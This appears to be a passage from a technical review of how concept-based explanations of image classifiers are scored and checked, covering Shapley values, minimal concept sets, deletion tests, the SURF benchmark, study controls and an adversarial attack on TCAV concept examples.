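Shapley values also don't distinguish the two cases from a head without any interaction. The effect of removing a single concept distinguishes all three, but only if you also know the effect of removing both. Otherwise, a zero effect could simply mean that the head ignores the concept.

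Testing every pair is practical for a small dictionary. There are 1,378 pairs among 53 concepts, but more than 33 million among the 8,192 entries of Sharma's sparse autoencoder. Testing pairs can also miss redundancy among three or more concepts. If a bird's beak, feathers or wings alone are enough to keep the logit at 4, removing any one or two of them doesn't change it, and the interaction term for each pair is 4 − 4 − 4 + 4 = 0. The redundancy appears only when the analyst removes all three, or measures a pair with the third already removed.

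Group ablation removes a set of concepts at once and credits the group with the resulting drop. Bau and colleagues' experiment with neurons showed why this matters, because removing the 20 most important neurons for ski resorts reduced accuracy on that class much more than removing the top four. If the analyst instead removes concepts one after another and credits each with the drop that follows, the credit each concept gets depends on the order. In the bird example, the concept removed second gets credit for the full drop of 4.

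Shapley values can also be computed for groups. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) gives a formula that corrects for duplicates by counting a group as a single member and averaging its effect over sets of the remaining parts. For example, if the dictionary has two entries for the beak and one for feathers, and any one of the three is enough for "bird", separate Shapley values give each entry 4/3. The beak then gets about 2.67 in total and feathers get 1.33. Counting the two beak entries as one group gives the beak and feathers 2 each, as if the beak had only one entry.

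The difficulty is choosing the groups. It is easy to find entries with nearly parallel vectors, or entries that match the same human label, as in the groups of up to three that Klotz and colleagues used. But similar vectors or labels don't show that either a beak or feathers is enough evidence for the head, and finding that out requires removing both together.

### Minimal sets that keep or change the label

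In 2026, Canizales and colleagues replaced scores for single concepts with lists of concept sets. A label-keeping set, which they call an abductive explanation, is a group of concepts that keeps the label the same whichever of the other concepts the analyst removes. A label-changing set, which they call a contrastive explanation, is a group whose removal changes the label. Both must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set within them would do.

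If the label changes when the logit falls to 0, the two cases give opposite results:

| | Label-keeping sets | Label-changing sets |
|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | {beak}, {feathers} | {beak, feathers} |
| Both needed | {stripes, horse shape} | {stripes}, {horse shape} |

The sets show which concepts are enough to produce the label, so they depend on how far the class's logit is above its closest rival's. If two concepts each add 2 to the class's logit and the rival's logit is 1, either concept is enough. If the rival's logit is 3, both are needed. The sets don't measure how much each concept contributes.

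Fully checking a label-keeping set would mean testing every combination of the other concepts. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the head is monotonic: if the network gives the original label with some concepts removed, putting one of them back doesn't change that label. The analyst then needs only one run of the network, with everything outside the set removed, to check whether the label stays the same.

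The assumption fails when a concept supports a rival class. A classifier might label a picture "fire engine" from the ladder alone, then switch to "school bus" when the analyst restores the wheels. To see how often this happens, Canizales and colleagues took the 50 most common sets for a group of images with the same label or the same error. They added ten random concepts to each set, one at a time, and checked whether the set still kept the label or, for label-changing sets, still changed it. Label-keeping sets passed between 52.5 and 99.1 per cent of these checks, depending on the network and the images, and label-changing sets passed between 72.0 and 93.9 per cent.

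These failures matter for label-keeping sets, because a set that passes the quick test may not be enough to keep the label when some other concepts return. The pass rate was 52.5 per cent for satellite pictures of rivers that a ResNet18 labelled as cropland, which makes it hard to justify calling such a set sufficient. Canizales and colleagues prove that minimal label-changing sets don't need the assumption. If removing only part of a set already changes the label, that part is a smaller label-changing set, so the larger one wasn't minimal. This guarantee requires checking all the smaller sets.

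The experiments used ResNet18, VGG19 and CLIP, with photographs of objects and animals and with satellite images. CLIP turned written descriptions into the concept vectors. For ResNet18 and VGG19, linear maps carried the activations into CLIP's space for the removal and then back. The vocabularies had 150 to 300 concepts, so testing every set was impossible. One search tested only sets of one or two concepts, up to 45,150 sets for a vocabulary of 300. Another built label-keeping and label-changing sets together, using the fact that every set of one kind must share a concept with every set of the other. A third took sets found for one image and tried them on similar images.

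For cars that a ResNet18 classified correctly, the third search found an average of 548 label-keeping sets and 1,602 label-changing sets per image when it removed concepts by the orthogonal method. This suggests that many combinations of concepts can support the same label, although some combinations may differ only in using different words for nearly the same direction. In the four groups of images presented in most detail, under at least one removal method, five or fewer sets were enough to cover every image. Short sets generally covered more images than long ones.

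Some common sets made little sense. In CLIP, "fairy" and "coal" were among the most common explanations for correctly classified images of annual crops. The network may respond to those directions, or the vectors may not represent the concepts they are named after. VGG19 had the most implausible sets, which Canizales and colleagues suggest may be due to poor maps to CLIP's space rather than how the network classifies images.

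### Objections to Shapley values

*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (Lei You, 2026) proves that Shapley values can't detect redundancy. In the proof, two identical models each score 1 alone, and using both adds nothing. Each gets a Shapley value of ½, even though either could replace the other. The proof is about whole models, but it applies to concepts as well because this is the bird case with a score of 1 instead of 4. In a simulation with a strong model, its copy and a specialist, the copy got a high Shapley value and the specialist got a low one.

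The alternative is to measure the part of a model's response that no weighted average of the other models can reproduce, which is zero for a copy. For concepts, such a score would help an analyst decide which dictionary entries can be dropped, but it would be a poor measure of contribution, because two copies would both score zero even though dropping both would lose their entire contribution. The Shapley value is a way to divide credit, and dividing it equally between two copies is reasonable. As Lei You also says, Shapley values are meant for sharing rewards, so the proof is an objection only to using them to find redundancy.

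Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, object that Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant features, by which they mean features that belong to no minimal label-keeping set. One of their classifiers takes three binary inputs and returns 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₁ is 0 and x₃ is 1. For the input (1, 0, 1) it returns 0. Knowing that x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0 is enough to determine that output, so x₃ is irrelevant.

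Huang and Marques-Silva define v(S) as the classifier's average output over all inputs that agree with the original on the features in S. The Shapley values are then −0.25 for x₁, −0.375 for x₂ and +0.125 for x₃. The irrelevant feature, x₃, gets credit because the average includes inputs where x₁ is 0, and x₃ matters for those inputs.

Using ablation doesn't avoid the problem. If removing a feature means setting it to 0, the values become −0.5, 0 and +0.5. The irrelevant x₃ now has a value as large in magnitude as x₁'s, while x₂ gets 0 because it was already at the baseline. The best defense of averaging over cases where other features are missing is that it also gives the beak credit when feathers are present. An analyst who wants to credit unused alternatives has to accept some credit for features that couldn't have affected this prediction. Minimal sets are better for someone who only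 wants to know which features were enough to produce the label.

Nagarajan and colleagues describe a related problem, in which an image region raises a class's logit when little else is visible but lowers it in the complete image. If a marker adds 3 by itself and subtracts 1 when the rest of the image is present, its Shapley value is ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = 1, although removing it from the real image would raise the logit. They propose using the least core, another method from game theory, which divides the logit so that each group of regions gets at least what it would produce alone, or falls short by as little as possible. In their experiments, which included an artificial marker and ordinary photographs, Shapley values often gave regions that lower the logit in the complete image more credit than the least core did.

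The least core doesn't always give a better division. With only two parts, it also assigns 1 to the marker if the rest of the image alone has a logit of 6. For the bird, it assigns 2 each to the beak and the feathers, and for the zebra, it allows any split between the stripes and the horse shape from 0 and 4 to 4 and 0. But the required shortfall differs between the bird and the zebra. The beak and the feathers would each produce 4 alone, so a total of 4 leaves each of them 2 short. The stripes and the horse shape each produce nothing alone, so their shortfall is zero.

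All of these methods require a lot of computation. The least core has a condition for every group of parts, so it also needs approximations when there are many parts. Sobol indices can take tens of thousands of runs per image with a large dictionary, as they did in the FaCT experiments. Approximate scores may also rank concepts differently from exact ones. Huang and Marques-Silva compared exact Shapley values with approximations from SHAP, a widely used tool, and found that the two almost never ranked the features in the same order.

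Sparse autoencoders reduce the computation because most entries are inactive in any one image. With a zero baseline, an inactive entry has a Shapley value of zero, as Khakzar and colleagues prove for inactive neurons. If 32 of 8,192 entries are active, an analyst can ignore the rest and sample random orders of those 32. Two hundred orders would take about 6,400 runs of the head. Testing all 496 pairs for interactions, with the other entries left in place, would take about 500 runs but could miss redundancy among three or more entries.

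## How contribution scores are checked

Ablation, gradients, Shapley values and Sobol indices can rank the same concepts differently, so an analyst needs a way to decide which ranking to trust. Because nobody knows the true contributions in a real network, most tests check whether a score predicts how the network's output changes when an analyst removes concepts.

### Removing concepts in order of importance

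Fel and colleagues adapted three such tests from earlier work on pixel heatmaps. C-Deletion has four steps:

1. Write the image's activation as coefficients, and score every concept with the method under test.
2. Set the coefficient of the highest-scoring concept to zero, rebuild the activation, run the head and record the output.
3. Do the same with the next concept, leaving the earlier ones at zero, and continue until no concepts remain.
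4. Plot the output against the number of concepts removed, and measure the area under the curve.

A good score ranks the most important concepts first, so removing concepts in that order makes the output fall early and leaves a small area under the output curve. C-Insertion starts with every coefficient at zero and restores the concepts in the same order, so a larger area is better.

In the fire engine example, red adds 3 to the logit, the ladder adds 2 and wheels add 1. Removing them in that order takes the logit from 6 to 3, 1 and 0. The area under this curve is 7 if each removal counts as one step. The reverse order gives 6, 5, 3 and 0, with an area of 11. C-Insertion gives 11 for the first order and 7 for the reverse. Both tests depend only on the order, so a method that assigned contributions of 30, 2 and 1 would score the same as one that assigned 3, 2 and 1.

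C-μFidelity also uses the sizes of the scores. The analyst removes a random set of concepts, records the drop in the output and adds up the scores of the removed concepts, then repeats this for many sets of the same size and calculates the correlation between the drops and the sums. Removing two concepts at a time from the fire engine lowers the logit by 5, 4 or 3, depending on the pair. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 give the same sums, so the correlation is 1. Scores of 30, 2 and 1 give sums of 32, 31 and 3, and the correlation is 0.88. But scores of 300, 200 and 100 would also get a correlation of 1, so none of the three tests checks that a contribution of 3 means 3 logits.

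Fel and colleagues ran the tests at four depths of a ResNet50, with eight ways of scoring concepts and ten ImageNet classes. On average, the scores were more faithful towards the last layer on all three tests. One likely reason is that less non-linear computation follows a late layer, so the effects of separate removals combine more simply. The layers aren't fully comparable, though, because each has its own dictionary of concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues point out that a fair comparison of scores needs a single set of concepts from one layer. Otherwise, differences in the number of concepts, or in how evenly importance is spread across them, also affect the curve.

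### Why several scores are optimal at the penultimate layer

Fel and colleagues prove that four scores get the best possible result on all three tests at the penultimate layer. The four scores are occlusion (their name for ablating one concept at a time), gradient times input, integrated gradients and RISE.

The proof relies on the head being linear, so that removing a concept always subtracts the same amount, uᵢ(vᵢ·w), from the logit. Removing concepts in order from the largest amount to the smallest therefore gives the lowest possible logit at every step. All four scores rank the concepts in this order. For C-μFidelity, the drop in the logit from removing a set is the sum of its concepts' amounts, so the correlation is 1.

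The plain gradient has no such guarantee, because it doesn't account for how much of a concept the image contains. It could rank a concept first even if that concept's coefficient is zero, and removing it would then change nothing.

At earlier layers, there may be no removal order that is best at every step. In the bird example, either the beak or the feathers alone are enough for a logit of 4. If sky adds 1, the total is 5. Removing sky lowers the logit more than removing any other single concept, leaving 4. The pair whose removal lowers it most is the beak and the feathers, which leaves 1. No order can start with sky and also have the beak and the feathers as its first two concepts.

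Ablating one concept at a time gives the sky a score of 1 and the beak and feathers a score of 0, so C-Deletion removes the sky first. The logit drops from 5 to 4, stays at 4, then drops to 0, and the area under this curve is 10.5. Shapley values give the beak and feathers 2 each and the sky 1, so C-Deletion removes the sky last. The logit then stays at 5 after the first removal and drops to 1 and then 0, which reduces the area to 8.5. A deletion test can therefore reveal redundancy that single ablations miss.

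### Judging ablation by ablation

These tests are partly circular because they use ablation to judge an ablation score. Fel and colleagues set coefficients to zero both to calculate the occlusion score and to run C-Deletion. The test checks whether the effects of removing concepts one at a time predict the effect of removing several, so an ablation score can fail it at earlier layers but not at the penultimate layer.

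At any layer, though, an error in how a concept is removed affects both the score and the test. If the toy layer's dictionary lacks grass, rebuilding the activation without stripes gives stripes a contribution of 5.7 instead of 4.5. C-Deletion also measures a drop of 5.7, which seems to confirm the score. The drop would be the same if the stripe vector were mislabelled "grass", because the test doesn't use the names.

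In an extreme case, the test can't fail. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) writes a class score as a sum of concept contributions, subtracts the largest few, and presents the average drop in the score as a test of causal influence. No part of the network runs again, so the drop equals the sum of the subtracted contributions even if they are wrong. The result can show that a few concepts make up most of the score, but not that CLIP relies on them.

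Deletion tests remain common. For example, *ConEx* (2026), which presents a method for explaining images with automatically found concepts, measures concept faithfulness by concept insertion and deletion.

### Reproducing the network's output

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) reject deletion tests partly because nobody knows how to delete a concept properly. Setting a concept to zero should remove all of it and leave the other concepts unchanged, but common baselines don't guarantee this. Averaging over the values the concept could plausibly take would be more accurate, but it takes a lot of computation.

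The second reason is that the edited activation may be unlike any that real images produce. Kumar and Ahuja add that someone could exploit this. They cite an attack on pixel and feature attributions in which researchers hid a model's reliance on an undesirable feature by changing the model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. They don't discuss how much this matters at the final linear layer, where they run their own tests, but it should matter much less there because a linear head has no hidden pathways.

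Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), doesn't remove anything. It checks whether someone could calculate the network's outputs from the explanation. For each class, the explanation consists of K concepts, each with a strength u in the image and an importance α. SURF predicts the class's logit, apart from its constant, as

ŷ = α₁u₁ + … + α_K u_K

This formula is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the part of the network under study. Kumar and Ahuja chose a weighted sum so that a person could get from the explanation to the output with little further computation. They also wanted the measure to use the importances and to count errors on every class.

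SURF measures two errors. One is the average absolute difference between the real and predicted logits. The other compares the probabilities:

probability error = ½ Σ |p − p̂|, summed over the classes and averaged over images

The probability error is 0 if the predicted and actual probabilities match and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 for "zebra", "horse" and "cow" give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If an explanation predicts logits of 1, 0.5 and 0, the probabilities become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The label and the order of the classes are right, but the probability error is 0.36.

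### A check with random explanations

To compare SURF with earlier measures, Kumar and Ahuja built explanations whose faithfulness they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 they had fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a dataset of images of 101 kinds of object.

The exact explanation has one concept per class. Its vector is the class's weight vector scaled to length one, and its importance is the original length. In the toy layer, the zebra weights (1, −0.5) have a length of about 1.12, and the concept's strength in the meadow picture is about 4.02. Their product is 4.5, the correct logit. Kumar and Ahuja then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the vectors as well. The table gives the probability error under three measures, averaged over ten repetitions.

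| Explanation | SURF | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Exact vectors, random importances | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random vectors and importances | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

ICE's measure still gave a perfect score after the importances had become random, because it rebuilds the activation from the concepts without using the importances. It tests whether the concepts contain enough information, but not whether one concept, such as stripes, contributed more than another, such as grass.

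ConceptSHAP's measure gave the fully random explanation a much better score than the exact one. The measure trains a network with about a million parameters to rebuild the activation. Such a network can probably recover the class from 101 random measurements of the activation, so the good score is due to the trained network rather than the explanation. The exact explanation may have scored poorly because the training went badly.

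Kumar and Ahuja did not include deletion tests in this check, so their results don't show that deletion tests would fail it. When an explanation has several concepts per class, random importances would order them randomly, which should usually worsen the C-Deletion score.

### The benchmark on ResNet-50

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven ways of finding and scoring concepts. Three of them are new here. CDISCO finds concept vectors with singular value decomposition, which is related to PCA. MCD represents each concept by several directions, and HU-MCD does the same but finds its concepts in image segments. Each method had five concepts per class, except that the sparse autoencoder had 505 entries shared by all 101 classes, with five active at a time. The last row repeats the random explanation from the previous table.

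| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Same top label | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Random | 0.883 | 3.17 | 1.3% | 0.00 |

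The rank correlation compares the order of the classes by predicted output with their order by the network's actual output. CRAFT's predicted top label matched the network's for 90.6 per cent of images, but its probability error was almost the same as a random explanation's. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods, including the autoencoder, is faithful.

They suggest two causes. First, most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, but SURF also uses those concepts to predict the class's logit for all other images. For example, the concepts for "zebra" have to predict a low zebra logit for a picture of a piano. Second, most of the methods don't require their concepts to reproduce the logits. MCD and HU-MCD do, but only by adding a remainder that has no interpretation and that the benchmark leaves out.

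The autoencoder also had the lowest probability error on two other networks. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), a preprint, reports errors of 0.226 for InceptionV3 and 0.567 for VGG11, compared with 0.652 and 0.844 for CRAFT. But on VGG11, the autoencoder's top label matched the network's for 62.4 per cent of images, while ICE's matched for 93.7 per cent. A ranking of methods on one network and one measure may therefore not hold for others.

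### How much the benchmark proves

The benchmark results are good evidence that people can't use most of these explanations to calculate the final layer's output. They are weaker evidence that the methods pick out the wrong concepts, because SURF treats every importance score as a weight in a sum.

CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices and ICE's are TCAV scores, and neither is measured in logits. For example, two concepts that contribute 3 and 1 to a logit of 4 have Sobol indices of 0.9 and 0.1. If both coefficients are 1, SURF predicts a logit of 1, an error of 3, even though the ranking is right and would get the best possible C-Deletion score. For MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja set each importance to the dot product of the concept vector and the class weights, which is the correct weight for a linear sum.

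CRAFT's error of 0.878 doesn't necessarily mean that its vectors are bad. In the check with random explanations, exact vectors with random importances had an error of 0.862, so the importances alone can cause an error this large. CRAFT's rank correlation of 0.068 doesn't show that its vectors are bad either, because exact vectors with random importances reached only 0.13. The low correlation is a separate problem from scale, since multiplying all the predicted logits by one number wouldn't change it. Fitting one scale factor per class before measuring the error would help to separate errors of scale from poor ranking.

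CRAFT normally uses 25 concepts per class and ICE uses 10, but limiting them to five doesn't seem to explain their results. When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number, CRAFT and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure, while MCD and HU-MCD improved and then levelled off.

SURF's main limit is that it works only at the final linear layer. At earlier layers, the logit is not a weighted sum of the concepts, so even a correct explanation could fail the check. Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge this limit and leave an extension to future work.

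Unlike ablation, SURF uses only unedited images, so it also can't tell apart concepts that always occur together. If every image had equal amounts of stripes and grass, an explanation that credited grass with the effect of stripes would have no error under SURF, even though removing grass would not change the prediction. A causal claim such as "the network relied on grass" therefore needs an intervention, even if the intervention is imperfect.

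Deletion tests and SURF can also rank methods differently. *FACE* (2025), which proposes another concept extraction method, reports deletion scores of 0.752 for CRAFT and 0.484 for ICE on an ImageNet ResNet-34 (higher is better in that paper). In Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark, ICE did better than CRAFT. The two results don't contradict each other, because they come from different networks and images. FACE's figures also compare different sets of concepts. CRAFT's explanations were sparser, so removing its top concepts may change the prediction more simply because fewer concepts account for most of the importance.

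### Swapping concepts between images

An analyst can also swap concept coefficients between images instead of setting them to zero. *Why Fake?* (2026) does this with a detector of deepfakes, images that someone has generated or altered to deceive. The paper splits each image's activation into concept coefficients and a base component, then combines the base of one image with the coefficients of another. If the coefficients contain the evidence the detector uses, its prediction for the combination should match its prediction for the image that supplied the coefficients. It did in 87.34 per cent of cases.

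Taking the swapped coefficients from a real image avoids the need to choose an artificial baseline, but the combination may still be unnatural. If the detector chooses only between "real" and "fake", many pairs of images would have the same prediction anyway. Restricting the test to pairs with different predictions would make the figure easier to interpret. The swap replaces all the coefficients at once, so it tests whether the concepts together carry the evidence, but not whether each concept's score is right.

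### Controls for a careful study

A large effect from removing stripes is weak evidence that the network relies on stripes if removing anything else would have had a similar effect. The simplest control is to remove a random direction instead, but the analyst should move the activation equally far in both cases. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, projecting out a random direction typically moves the activation by only about 2 per cent of its length. Removing a concept can move it much further, so without matching the distances, the random direction would have less effect even if the network didn't rely on the concept in particular.

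*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) uses this kind of control on systems that flag unusual events in surveillance video. The researchers described each video as a graph of people, actions and outcomes, removed the chains leading to an outcome, and had a generative model rebuild the video's features. They also removed the same number of random nodes and checked that this changed the features by about as much. Removing the outcome chains changed the scores of all six detectors far more than removing random nodes did.

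They also tried training the generative model to make the rebuilt features differ when a relevant chain was missing. The change in a detector's score then depended on how far the features had moved, not on which content was missing. An analyst who hadn't measured that distance could have mistaken the change for evidence that the detector relied on the missing content.

A random direction, even one of equal size, is a weaker control than other concepts active in the same image. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares removing the top concepts with removing the same number chosen at random from those that contribute positively to the prediction. If removing the top concepts still has a larger effect, the ranking provides information beyond which concepts are active.

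A study should also choose its concepts on one set of images and measure their effects on another. Suppose an analyst tests 8,192 dictionary entries whose true average effect is zero, and each measured average has a standard error of 0.01. The largest measured effect will usually be close to 0.04 by chance alone, which the analyst could discover by measuring that entry again on new images. Kumar and Ahuja, for example, find concepts and their importances on training images and calculate the errors on test images.

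The third control is to repeat the whole analysis with newly trained dictionaries. This matters most for ordinary sparse autoencoders, because in *Archetypal SAE* only about half of their concepts reappeared in a second run. Results can also vary widely between runs of other methods. In FACE's five runs, ICE's deletion score of 0.484 had a standard deviation of 0.063, so a difference of 0.05 between two methods, each run once, would be weak evidence that one is better.

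### An attack on the concept examples

When a concept vector comes from example images, the examples need checking too. Brown and Kvinge (2023), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, changed TCAV's results by altering only the example images that define a concept, not the network or the images it was classifying.

The pixels of each example picture of stripes were changed slightly to move the picture's activation towards the average activation of unrelated images. No pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A vector fitted to the altered pictures no longer points towards stripes, although the pictures still look striped. A targeted version moved the activations towards the average for a different concept.

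The attack worked on InceptionV1, though its strength varied with the layer and the class. After Brown and Kvinge altered the examples of "scaly", the concept seemed much less important for several classes of snake. When they moved pictures of corgis towards the "honeycombed" texture, corgis seemed important for recognising honeycombs. Alterations made for InceptionV1 also lowered the score of stripes for "zebra" in a MobileNetV2 and in all but one of the tested blocks of a vision transformer, so an attacker may not need access to the network under study.

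Brown and Kvinge repeated each TCAV calculation with 70 different sets of random images, and the effect remained. Kim and colleagues' significance test also changes the random images, but this doesn't protect against the attack because the altered examples stay the same each time. Adding ordinary random noise to the examples shifted the scores too, so the problem can arise without an attacker.

The attack on concept vectors was not tested with ablation, but it changes the vector itself, so ablating with that vector would remove the wrong direction. An analyst can look for this weakness by fitting the vector to several separate sets of examples and to slightly noisy copies of them, then repeating the ablation with each vector.
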